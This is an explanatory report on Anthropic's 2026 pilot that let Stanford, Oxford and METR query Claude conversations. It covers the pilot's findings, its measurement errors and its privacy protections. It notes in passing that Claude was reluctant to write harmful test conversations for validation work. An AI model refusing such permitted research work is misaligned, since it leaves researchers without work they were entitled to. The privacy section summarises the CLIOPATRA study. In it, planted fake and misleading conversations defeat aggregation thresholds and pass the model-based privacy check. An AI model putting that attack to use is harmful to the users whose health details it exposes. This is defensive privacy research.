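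For the full run, Anthropic drew a separate random sample of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 for each group. Stanford's sample contained 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May. Stanford and Oxford studied conversations on the Claude.ai website, while METR studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

All the users were on Free, Pro or Max, Anthropic's plans for individuals. Anthropic left out customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who reaches Claude through the API. For METR, it sampled only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Leaving out the Team and Enterprise plans and the API protects business customers, but it complicates research on work, since people whose employers pay for Claude may use it differently from people who pay for it themselves.

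An invented example shows what happens next. Suppose a shop owner asks Claude for help drafting a contract with a supplier.

1. **Answering.** Claude reads the conversation and answers each facet. On the question about stakes, it notes that the contract will bind the owner, that another company will see it and that a mistake could be expensive. It chooses "high stakes".
2. **Counting.** The tool adds one to the number of high-stakes conversations. A multiple-choice facet needs nothing more.
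3. **Summarising.** The conversation passes the screener, so Claude also writes a sentence about the task, such as "draft a supply contract". Its instructions are to leave out anything private, including names.
4. **Clustering.** Software turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the sentences into clusters. It assigns each sentence to the nearest cluster centre, recalculates the centres and repeats.
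5. **Applying the threshold.** The tool drops any cluster that falls below a minimum number of users or conversations, or merges it with others.
6. **Describing.** Claude looks at examples from each remaining cluster and writes a name and a short description, again without private details. Stanford asked for names phrased as instructions, such as "Submit a regulatory compliance filing".
7. **Auditing and grouping.** A model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. The tool then arranges related clusters under broader headings.

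*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) set out this basic design when Anthropic first introduced the tool. The paper also describes how Anthropic's safety staff use the tool differently. Safety runs skip the threshold and the privacy audit, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts to investigate abuse.

In Stanford's sample, 19,447 conversations passed the high-stakes screener, and the tool sorted them into 61 clusters under 11 headings. Across all 17 facets, the researchers received 891 clusters, each with its size, a description and a breakdown by every other facet. The breakdowns let Stanford compare, for example, the lengths of high-stakes and trivial conversations without learning how long any particular conversation was.

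### Checking and delivering the results

Before handing over the results, Anthropic staff read every cluster to check for privacy risks, safety risks and quality problems. The table shows how much of the open-ended material they redacted or removed.

| Group | Data | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
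| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Much of the review concerned misuse. Some clusters described people breaking Anthropic's rules, for instance by seeking help with a prohibited activity. Anthropic shared most of these but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. It gave the researchers a brief reason each time it changed or removed a cluster. Anthropic also passes aggregate results about rule-breaking to its Safeguards team, so outside researchers' questions can help the company enforce its rules.

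The Oxford figures leave out the largest single removal. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. This may well have been the right decision, but Oxford could not check it because it could not read the conversations. Anthropic could instead have delivered the results with a warning and let the researchers decide whether to use them.

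Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations from Stanford's data because they violated its usage policies, which would mean that the study leaves out much of the misuse. But Anthropic says that most descriptions of misuse stayed in. Anthropic's account is probably more precise, since it did the redacting. The difference could change Stanford's main percentages by only a few points, but it would matter a great deal to anyone using the data to study misuse.

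The Societal Impacts team made the final decision about what to share. This is better than leaving the decision to a publicity department, since the team does research and set up the pilot to support independent work. But its members are still Anthropic employees, and the published procedure includes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

Anthropic used Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets, to release the exact outputs that the groups received. Other researchers can use them to check the groups' calculations or look for patterns the groups missed, but they cannot run a new question on the same conversations.

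### What Stanford found

The groups had about 60 days to analyse their results and send a first write-up to Anthropic, which checked it for accuracy. Stanford's full paper is dated November 2026.

The Stanford researchers classified the stakes of 20% of conversations as ephemeral, 24% as operational, 44% as consequential and 12% as high. The last two categories made up 56% of the work, whereas earlier studies had suggested that people mostly give AI work for which nobody will hold them to account. Legal and financial guidance had the highest average stakes, with about 24% of its conversations classified as high stakes, and academic coursework had the lowest.

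Those percentages leave out conversations with no task to assess, which made up 34% of the sample. Anthropic summarised the result as "over half of Claude conversations", which is too high. If 56% of the remaining 66% were consequential or high stakes, the share of all conversations was about 37%. The screener's results are consistent with this correction. It found high-stakes tasks in 7.8% of the whole sample, close to the 7.9% you get by taking 12% of 66%.

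There is a similar mistake in the paper's abstract, which gives 67% as the share of conversations in which Claude actively taught the user. The researchers calculated that share after screening out the 30% of conversations in which the user was not trying to learn anything. Claude taught in 117,544 conversations, or 47% of the full sample.

Stanford also found that conversations grew longer as the stakes rose, from an average of 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and that users made their requests more precise. The share of conversations in which people used Claude's output without changing it fell from 21% to 13%. Overall, the user led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. Claude did most or all of the work in 18%, more often for tasks such as making slides (59%) than for personal medical guidance (5%).

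People reworked Claude's output in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks, the highest share, but in only 52% of those about high-stakes tasks. Between the same two levels, the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues first interpret this rise as a sign that users examine the output most closely when it matters most, but in their conclusion they warn that the same shift might weaken human oversight. Either could be true, because someone who asks what a clause in a contract means may be checking Claude's work or simply accepting it. The researchers would have to read the conversations to tell which.

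The study also covered friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, such as a vague request or a wrong answer. It appeared in 49.7% of conversations. The most common cause, in 42% of these cases, was that the user left something out and Claude then misread the request. Users tried to fix the problem 79% of the time. When they challenged Claude's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning in 81.5% of cases. Simply rewording a request worked less well. Challenging Claude may not have caused the better results, since people who know enough to argue may have been more likely to succeed anyway.

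Finally, the researchers compared the 19 countries with at least 2,000 conversations each, using an index of how prepared governments are to use AI. Claude taught at similar rates in all of them, but users in better-prepared countries were more likely to ask for explanations (r = 0.54) and less likely to use the output directly (r = −0.46). These correlations justify only further investigation, because they cover just 19 countries and people who choose to use Claude.

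### What Oxford and METR have found so far

Neither Oxford nor METR appears to have published a full write-up as of early December 2026. The public information comes from Anthropic's August summary and the released data.

Oxford is studying how people feel while using Claude and how this relates to Claude's behaviour. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Eccentric behaviour from Claude was associated with more intellectual engagement. Absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to each other in much the same way as in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

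These are associations, and they could run in either direction, since a friendly user may draw out a friendly reply. The same model also rated both the user's mood and Claude's manner from the same transcript, so one rating may have influenced the other.

METR wanted usage data because its own experiments had run into trouble. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported problems with the selection of tasks in its trials of how much AI speeds up software developers, and planned to make more use of observational data. That month METR (2026) also tried out a method on Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff. It calculated a time savings factor:

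time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

A task that would take a person three hours alone and one hour with Claude has a factor of 3. Because the person did use AI, a model has to estimate how long the task would have taken without it.

In the pilot, METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI to the time they took with different Claude models. Anthropic chose a sampling window that included the release of a new model, so METR could compare usage before and after the release. Preliminary results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones.

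METR compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. This means Claude's estimates tend to be higher for tasks that take longer, but they could still all be too high. Doubling every estimate would not change the correlation, but it would double every time savings factor.

The comparison between models is more reliable, because a constant error would affect both models equally and cancel out when METR divided one factor by the other. The error would not cancel if people gave the newer model different kinds of tasks and Claude misjudged those by a different amount. People may well give the newer model harder tasks, since a more capable model makes them worth attempting. METR will need to address this in its full write-up before anyone can treat the difference between models as a measure of progress.

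METR's project overlapped with Anthropic's own *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which had analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people usually decided what to do while Claude decided how to do it. Anthropic put METR in touch with its economics team and thought this improved both sides' work. The overlap gives METR a chance to reach a different conclusion from similar data, which is one of the main reasons to let outsiders ask questions. Close contact with the company's economists could make a different conclusion less likely, but it could also help METR avoid mistakes.

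### Why the pilot was slow and costly

The pilot took about six months, from the first partnerships to the publication of Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* on 26 August 2026. Anthropic said the pilot was slow for an AI company and took a lot of resources to run.

Computing was probably a small part of the expense. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, and at that rate a sample of 250,000 would cost about $122. The pilot's runs may have cost much more because they used newer models and many detailed facets, but even ten times as much would be only about $1,200 per group. Anthropic paid for all the full runs and, where necessary, for the groups' tests on WildChat.

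Staff time was likely the larger cost. Anthropic's researchers helped with each configuration, and its lawyers and privacy specialists reviewed it. Someone then had to read every cluster, and Stanford's results alone included several hundred open-ended ones.

These reviews also prevented the outside groups from rewriting their questions many times over several weeks as results came in, as Anthropic's own researchers do. Each new set of results would have needed another privacy review, which Anthropic judged would have made the studies infeasible. The groups instead had to refine their wording on WildChat and then run each question once on Claude conversations. If a question failed, as one of Oxford's apparently did, the group got no answer to it.

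### Was it the first of its kind?

Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The claim seems correct, but only with the qualifiers "public" and "independent".

Outside academics had already worked on private chatbot data. The 2025 studies of ChatGPT had co-authors from MIT and Harvard. In January 2026, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that Claude was distorting people's beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. Anthropic staff wrote that paper with co-authors from other institutions, and the ChatGPT studies also had company employees among their authors.

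The Stanford study differed in that respect. No Anthropic employee is an author, a Stanford grant supported the work, and the paper states that its conclusions belong to the researchers alone. The researchers still depended on Anthropic to run the tool, check the output and pay for the run, so "independent" is a fair description of the questions and analysis but not of the data collection. Calling the projects "studies" in August was also slightly early, because two of the three groups had only preliminary results.

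Meta's 2020 election project is an earlier example of outsiders directing research on a company's private records, but it was about social media, and Meta's researchers were co-authors.

### Plans to expand

Anthropic has not committed to a second round. It is considering what kinds of study it could support and how many it could run at once, and it has published a form for interested researchers. It promotes the released data on its *Societal Impacts* page, but it does not appear to have announced a new group of partners by early December 2026.

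Anthropic is looking for better ways to let outsiders develop their questions in advance, which would address the pilot's most frustrating limitation. It also intends to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster, after privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one cluster to a popular piece of software. A higher minimum would make unusual behaviour harder to study.

The pilot also could not follow the same users over time, so researchers could not use it to study, for example, whether people become more dependent on Claude over a year. Each group received a fresh sample from a single short window, and Anthropic has said it would need to reconsider the privacy risks before supporting longer-term research.

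No other AI company appears to have started a similar programme. OpenAI announced two schemes for outsiders on 16 November 2026, but neither is described as letting them query users' conversations. *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers up to 200,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* brings in METR and three other organisations to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

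## What a returned answer can show

The three groups in Anthropic's pilot received percentages and descriptions about conversations they could not read. A result is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. For example, Stanford's result that 12% of tasks were high stakes is valid if about 12% of those tasks really could have caused serious harm.

Researchers normally check an answer by reading some of the records behind it. Under query access, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the same method worked on conversations that someone could read. Anthropic admits that errors in its tool's answers are "hard to catch" because no one can read the underlying conversations.

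An answer can mislead even when Claude has followed its instructions. Shao and colleagues illustrate each level of stakes with a WildChat conversation. Their example of a "consequential" task is a request for a 1,000-word speech for a school politics course, because the speech has an audience, concerns a sensitive issue and can affect a grade. A student's report on burglar alarms counts only as "operational". Both labels fit the definitions, but readers who hear that people bring consequential work to Claude will probably imagine something more serious than a school speech. Such cases probably don't explain the main result, since coursework had the lowest average stakes of any type of work in the study.

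### Where errors come from

Small differences in wording can move many conversations from one category to another. Stanford asked how politely users addressed Claude, and the tool classified 81.5% as blunt and 11.6% as neutral. The prompt described blunt users as making bare requests with no softening language, and neutral users as matter-of-fact and without the usual markers of politeness. "Summarise this report" fits both descriptions. The combined figure of 93% is fairly reliable, but the split between blunt and neutral may largely reflect how Claude chose between the overlapping definitions.

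The most serious known case is the Oxford facet that Anthropic withheld because it suspected the facet was badly worded. Anthropic's staff reviewed descriptions, not conversations, so they were most likely to notice a fault if the descriptions looked odd. A badly worded question with plausible answers could have passed the same review.

A question can also make Claude find something that isn't there. Anthropic's guidance for its partners on interpreting clusters gives the hypothetical example of a facet about users' attitudes to running. Claude would assign an attitude to everyone, and might conclude that a person who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. If a facet covers what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem in every one, however minor.

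Stanford mostly avoided this by offering a "not applicable" option or by screening out irrelevant conversations first. But in 17,004 conversations that passed a screener about AI's effect on work, Claude had to rate the user's optimism from 1 to 5, with no option for users who had expressed no opinion. Someone who asks which accounting jobs AI might replace, for example, has not necessarily expressed one. Claude rated 63% of these users as optimistic, but it is hard to know how many had said anything optimistic.

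Cluster descriptions also tend to overstate harm. Claude writes them under instructions that clusters which "clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", and it is already inclined to name a problem when asked to look for one. Anthropic warns that a description can relabel legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". This bias makes the descriptions a poor basis for estimating how common a harm is, though it suits staff looking for abuse, who would rather check a harmless cluster than miss a harmful one.

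The boundaries between clusters can also change from run to run. If 2,000 people ask for help with a landlord, one run might put all their requests in a single cluster, and another might divide them between "write letters to landlords" and "resolve housing disputes". Anthropic says two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. The tool also merges clusters that are too small to report, so one description can cover unrelated activities.

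Some of Stanford's findings are based on an open-ended facet, including its finding that 42% of friction came from vague requests that Claude misread and its figures for how users responded to friction. Another run might give different percentages. The percentages for broad groups like these probably vary less than those for the small clusters inside them, because a conversation that moves to a neighbouring cluster will often stay in the same group.

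Conversations on several topics cause a different problem, because the tool puts each conversation in only one cluster per facet. If someone asks for a recipe and then for help with a redundancy letter, one request may be missing from the results. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, which would be about 25,000 in Stanford's sample. The losses may not be random. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues found that the tool's summaries of long, mixed conversations sometimes left out requests and typically kept the more harmful ones.

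A question that works on trial data may fail on real data. Tamkin and colleagues found that a large share of WildChat consisted of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, while coding and business tasks dominated on Claude.ai. Whether people use Claude's output unchanged is easy to answer for an image prompt but harder for a programming conversation in which the user pastes back an error message, because the user may have run the code as written or edited it first.

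Stanford's trial was also small, with ten hand-labelled conversations per facet. Even if Claude had labelled ten new conversations correctly, its true error rate could still have been as high as 26%, at a 95% confidence level.

### The published accuracy figures

The main published evidence on the tool's accuracy is still the 2024 paper by Tamkin and colleagues. Anthropic staff read 200 real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged whether Claude had summarised them correctly. They also checked the titles of 183 clusters. Separately, the researchers had Claude generate about 39,000 artificial conversations on known topics and measured how often the tool put them in the right broad category.

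| Test | Ordinary material | Potentially harmful material |
|---|---|---|
| Summary was accurate | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster title was accurate | 99% | 96% |
| Artificial conversation went into the right category | 94% | 84% |

Staff also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that about 3% did not clearly belong where the tool had put them. These are good results, and the models that read conversations have improved since 2024. But the 3% figure comes from facets about the topic of a conversation. It is usually obvious from the text that someone is asking about tax, while deciding whether they are frustrated, or whether Claude was too agreeable, takes judgement. Oxford's project is about the model's behaviour and the user's emotions. Anthropic did not validate facets about either in that paper, and says that nobody should cite its accuracy figures in support of them.

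The closest the paper comes to testing a judgement is comparing Claude's and human reviewers' ratings of how harmful the 200 conversations were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rank correlation was 0.84, so they put the conversations in a similar order, but this could happen even if Claude's scores were consistently too high. Half of the conversations had already been flagged, which also made agreement easier because many of the cases were far apart in harmfulness.

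### METR's check on time estimates

METR compared Claude's time estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. This let it test one kind of judgement without reading the private sessions. Anthropic reports a correlation but gives no figure. If METR also publishes the average size of the error, researchers could adjust for any tendency to guess too long or too short.

The February trial on METR's own staff suggests that they may need to. The trial compared GPT-5's estimates of task times with 34 human estimates. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three, but most were too long, partly because it tended to assume a task had succeeded if the user quit without complaining.

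The correlation in that test was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling from one hour to two the same as a doubling from ten to twenty. Anthropic had run a similar test in 2025 on software tasks with recorded times, and described the accuracy as promising. According to METR, the correlation there was 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude and 0.67 for people. Because the two tests used different tasks, they cannot show which model estimates more accurately. A correlation measured on one set of tasks may not hold for another, which also limits how far METR can apply its check on the developer study to ordinary Claude Code users.

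### Why rare behaviour is hard to count

A small error rate can ruin an estimate of something rare. Suppose a researcher asks how often Claude encourages a user's false belief. All the rates in this example are invented:

- The sample contains 250,000 conversations, and the behaviour really occurs in 1% of them, or 2,500.
- Claude detects 90% of the real cases, or 2,250.
- Claude also wrongly flags 3% of the other 247,500 conversations, or 7,425.

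The tool flags 9,675 conversations, or 3.87% of the sample. The researcher would report almost four times the true rate, and fewer than one in four flagged conversations would be real cases.

There is a standard correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 0.01, which is the correct 1%.

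The researcher, however, receives only the 3.87% and has to get the detection rate and the false-alarm rate elsewhere. The false-alarm rate matters most. If the researcher believed it was 2% instead of 3%, the formula would give 2.1%, more than double the true figure. If they believed it was 3.87%, the formula would give zero. But if they mistakenly believed the detection rate was 80%, the estimate would only rise to 1.1%.

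The same problem affects the pilot's real results. Claude found a high-stakes task in 7.8% of Stanford's conversations. With the invented error rates above, the true share would be 5.5%, and with a false-alarm rate of 6% it would be about 2%. Stanford's separate question about stakes gave nearly the same share, but this is little reassurance because the same tool answered both questions using almost the same definition.

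Comparisons between groups are safer if the error rates are the same in each. If the true rate in the example doubled to 2%, the flagged share would rise from 3.87% to 4.74%. The researcher would correctly see an increase but would think it was only 22%. If the true rate stayed at 1% and the false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 4%, the flagged share would rise even more, to 4.86%, although users' conversations hadn't changed. Someone comparing countries or Claude models therefore needs to know whether Claude judges conversations from each equally well. Tamkin and colleagues found only small differences between 15 languages, from 93% accuracy in Georgian to 95% in English, but again they were testing topics.

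Very rare behaviour may not appear in the results, because the tool drops or merges small clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

### Ways to check an answer

With query access, a researcher can't read a sample of the conversations, which would be the most obvious check. Query access permits all of the following checks, but the researcher controls only the first two.

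| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves uncertain | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "not applicable" option or a screener | Forced answers | Whether Claude uses it correctly | Researcher |
| Fixed categories | Unstable cluster boundaries | Whether the labels are right | Researcher |
| A hand-checked sample | False alarms and missed cases | Rates for very rare behaviour, unless the sample is large | Company staff or an intermediary |
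| Planted test records | Detection and false-alarm rates on known cases | Whether real conversations are harder to judge | Researcher and company |
| Repeated runs | Random variation | Mistakes that Claude makes every time | Company |

Fixed categories and a "not applicable" option take almost no effort to add, so researchers should use both whenever they want to report a percentage. But researchers must think of the categories in advance, so open-ended clusters are better for discovering uses that nobody expected.

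Checking a sample by hand would do the most to make the percentages trustworthy. Someone with permission to read the conversations would label a sample, compare the labels with Claude's, and return only the error rates. Anthropic says nobody, including its own employees, sees the underlying conversations when it uses the tool for research. But its staff read conversations to validate the tool in 2024, so the check is technically possible, and the obstacle is the company's policy on privacy.

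The choice of sample greatly affects how many people's conversations someone has to read. In the invented example, labelling 1,000 ordinary conversations would put the false-alarm rate between about 1.9% and 4.1%, so the true share, after correction, could be anything from zero to 2.2%. If the researcher instead read 400 of the flagged conversations, about 93 would be real cases. Combined with a known detection rate, this would narrow the true share to between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%.

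An intermediary independent of both the researchers and the company would be a better reader than company staff when the question is about harm. Even honest staff may give their employer's product the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. But using an intermediary would let another organisation see private conversations, which query access is supposed to avoid.

A researcher can't tell how many cases Claude missed by reading only the flagged conversations. In the example, about one in 960 unflagged conversations is a missed case, so a reader would have to read thousands to find a handful. Planted test records are an easier way to estimate the detection rate. The researcher writes or collects conversations with known answers, and the company runs the same question on them and reports how many Claude got right. Nobody's privacy is at risk if the conversations are invented or already public.

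Anthropic has considered planted conversations only as a threat, where an outsider secretly adds them to influence the results. It thought this impractical because the outsider would not know the question or the sampling dates, and random sampling would pick few of the planted conversations. These obstacles don't apply when the company adds the test records itself and counts them separately. The main weakness is that invented conversations are likely to be clearer than real ones. They can also be hard to produce. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude was reluctant to write harmful examples, and they thought this had lowered the quality of that test.

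Repeated runs would show which percentages are stable. The company could run a question five times and release only the range of answers, which would leave less extra material to review for privacy. Agreement between runs is still weak evidence of accuracy, because Claude may misread the same sentence in the same way each time. Using a different model for some runs would help, though two models can share a bias.

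For some questions, the company can also compare Claude's answers with automatic records. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, more than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. The label was therefore usually right when Claude applied it, but this figure doesn't show how many such sessions Claude missed. Outsiders could ask for the same comparison whenever the software logs the fact in question. This would help METR more than Oxford, because software doesn't log whether a user was enjoying the conversation.

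## When returned results are anonymous

Some of the checks that make an answer more trustworthy, such as running a question several times, also release more information about the people in the sample. Even the description of a cluster can identify someone. If it mentions the mayor of a small town and a bankruptcy, people in the town will know who it is about.

### Tests for anonymity

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as anonymous if they pass three tests:

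- No record isolation: no combination of details in the data belongs to just one person. If many people on a street wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both, that person stands out.
- No linkage: nobody can match the data to information about the same person from another source.
- No inference: nobody can use the data to reach a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual.

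The inference test is the hardest to apply, because almost any fact about a group supports a guess about its members. The EDPB gives the example of someone who reads that green is a popular colour and guesses that Connor likes green. The guess is about Connor but doesn't depend on data about him. In less obvious cases, the EDPB suggests producing the result once with the person's record and once without it. If the same conclusion follows both times, it doesn't come from that person's data.

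For results to be anonymous, the chance of identifying someone must be insignificant but need not be zero. That chance can depend on who holds the data, so a result may be anonymous to a researcher but not to the company that has the original conversations. The guidelines are still a draft, and Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the public had until 30 October to comment.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks a similar question. Its guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* requires the risk of identification to be "sufficiently remote". To judge this, organisations imagine a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify someone. The law firm Boyes Turner explains that this intruder is reasonably competent, has access to resources such as the internet, and makes enquiries, for example by talking to people who know the target.

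Anthropic combined the two approaches in its pilot's threat model, which sets out the attacks the released data should withstand. It adopted the EDPB's tests and assumed an intruder with access to the most capable AI models. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification quicker and cheaper.

Anthropic's threat model, however, assumes an intruder who has only the background information that a member of the public could reasonably obtain. Some real intruders would know more. The EDPB's list of people who might identify someone includes partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours. A former husband who knows about an unusual illness and a lawsuit might recognise someone from a description when a stranger would not.

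### Three hard cases

If a result shows that members of one small religious congregation have been asking Claude about debt, suspicion falls on all of them, even though nobody can tell which members asked. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which a manager learns that everyone on a team answered a survey and nobody scored the company's culture above 3 out of 5. The manager now knows that every member is critical, although the survey reported only totals.

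How large a group must be for results to be safe depends on the topic. Anthropic points out that narrowing a cluster about swimming to 20 real people is much less worrying than doing the same for a cluster about ending a relationship.

A result could reveal a company's unannounced product without revealing anything about a particular employee. It could therefore pass all three of the EDPB's tests, which protect people and not businesses. Anthropic still includes such leaks in its threat model, for reasons of commercial confidentiality. Leaving business accounts out of the pilot made these leaks less likely but didn't rule them out, because some people use personal accounts for work.

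Suppose a study finds that many people ask Claude how to cheat on their partners. This is unflattering, but nobody can use it to show that a particular person asked. Anthropic treats such findings as research results, not privacy harms, even if the company would prefer that people didn't use Claude that way. This rule is valuable because a company could otherwise cite privacy to suppress an embarrassing result.

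### How thresholds protect people and how they fail

An aggregation threshold hides small groups. If the minimum is 50 users and only three people in a sample asked about a rare disease, an intruder who suspects that a neighbour has the disease cannot use the results to confirm it.

Thresholds are less effective when an intruder can do arithmetic on several results. In Anthropic's example, 70% of users in a cluster of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% showed medium frustration. The tool hid the "high" category because it was too small, but the categories must add up to 100%, so exactly one conversation was high. In a cluster of 1,000, percentages rounded to whole numbers would reveal much less, since the missing category could contain from zero to about 20 conversations.

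Anthropic does not consider recovering a hidden count harmful in itself. That seems reasonable when the hidden category is frustration, but recovering the count would be harmful if the intruder also knew whose conversation it was, or if the category were "has told nobody about the diagnosis".

Two large groups that differ by one person can be more revealing. In this invented example, a researcher asks about users in one town, and the company's minimum is again 50:

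| Query | Users in the group | Users who discussed debt |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the town | 640 | 84 |
| Everyone except the mayor | 639 | 83 |

All four numbers are above the minimum, but together they show that the mayor discussed debt. The EDPB describes the same method using salaries. If six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and the five of them who work on one team earn €480,000, the sixth earns €70,000.

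The pilot's separate samples made this difficult, and Anthropic also hid overlaps between clusters if they were too small. Running several studies on one sample would increase the risk, but researchers would need a shared sample to check each other's answers.

#### Attacks with fake conversations

An intruder can also defeat a threshold by filling a group with fake users. If 49 of the 50 users in a group are fake, the group's description in effect describes the one real user. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this kind of attack in *CLIOPATRA*, using their own copy of Anthropic's tool. They mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from WildChat, added conversations designed to mislead the tool, and tried to learn each invented patient's disease.

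When the tool ran on Claude models and the attacker knew a patient's age, gender and five symptoms, the attack produced an answer for 26 of 100 patients in a dataset of 1,000 conversations. That number fell to 8 in a dataset of 10,000 conversations and 2 in a dataset of 100,000. Even in the largest dataset, the answers were all correct, whereas an informed guess would have been right about half the time.

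Across four families of models, the tool's automatic privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. Its stated reasons were often that age and gender are common facts and that the description contained no names. But a combination of common facts can still identify a person, which is why the EDPB tests combinations.

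Anthropic relies partly on attackers not knowing the question or the dates, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information. They also note that Anthropic has reported malicious users operating at a very large scale.

Random sampling is a stronger defence than secrecy. Suppose 100 million conversations took place during the sampling period, an invented figure, and the company drew 250,000. Each conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of being selected. The attacker would need to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would probably still be missing. Annamalai and colleagues always put the target in the dataset, so their success rates are much higher than an attacker could expect against the pilot. The defence is weaker for a study of a small country or a rare topic, where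 the company might have to include most of the relevant conversations.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the EDPB's comparison, with and without one person's record, into a mathematical limit. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1, the record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, and at ε = 1 about 2.7 times. A smaller ε gives more protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance, such as 1 in 100,000, for cases that exceed the limit.

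The company protects a count by adding random noise, usually drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of k/ε, where k is the most that one protected unit can add to the count. About 95% of the time, the noise is smaller than three times the scale. The table shows this range for a single count at two privacy settings.

| What the noise hides | k | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | ±3 | ±30 |
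| A user with up to 40 conversations | 40 | ±120 | ±1,200 |
| A user, if the company counts at most 5 conversations each | 5 | ±15 | ±150 |

Stanford's count of 19,447 high-stakes conversations would still be useful in every case, but a cluster of 60 would be nearly meaningless in most.

A guarantee that covers each conversation can be much weaker than one that covers each user. Suppose someone has 40 conversations about an illness, but the noise is only enough to hide one. The limit for that person becomes e^(40ε), which is about 55 at ε = 0.1 and more than 10^17 at ε = 1. If the company counts only five conversations per user, it can protect people with much less noise, but the results under-represent heavy users.

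Noise also makes the comparison involving the mayor reveal almost nothing, since the company might report 86 users with the mayor and 87 without. But an intruder who could repeat the queries would eventually average out the noise. The ε values of all the queries are therefore added together, so ten questions at ε = 0.1 use a total of ε = 1.

A company that sets a limit on total privacy loss, called a privacy budget, can answer only so many questions about the same conversations. One researcher's repeated runs would use up the budget for everyone else. Drawing samples that don't overlap eases the problem, because each conversation is then used in fewer studies.

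For multiple-choice questions, the loss of accuracy could be quite small. A study with 17 questions and a total privacy budget of ε = 1 per conversation would need noise of about ±51 on each count. Cross-tabulating every pair of questions would add 136 tables and raise the noise to about ±460. In a sample of 250,000, that would barely affect the largest categories but would swamp the small ones.

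Open-ended answers are harder to protect because there is no obvious way to add noise to a sentence. Anthropic's researchers gave this reason in 2024 for not offering a formal guarantee with their tool.

### Urania

Google researchers built Urania to offer such a guarantee for written descriptions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a process similar to Anthropic's but with noise at each stage that could reveal a conversation:

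1. A model summarises each conversation, and software converts the summary into an embedding.
2. A differentially private algorithm chooses the cluster centres, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. The system adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that appear too small.
4. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
5. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and selects the most common.
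6. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The model in Urania's last step never receives a conversation or its summary, so it cannot copy a secret from either. Anthropic Insights instead relies on models to leave out private details. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of people's prompts about images, used Urania partly for this reason.

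The guarantee comes with a large loss of detail. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by an ordinary, non-private system also appeared in Urania's results. The score was 0.907 with the noise turned off, 0.723 at the weakest privacy setting and 0.078 at the strongest. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, mainly because the private algorithm found fewer useful cluster centres.

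In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The ordinary system described the conversation's cluster as "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania's description was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on its keyword list.

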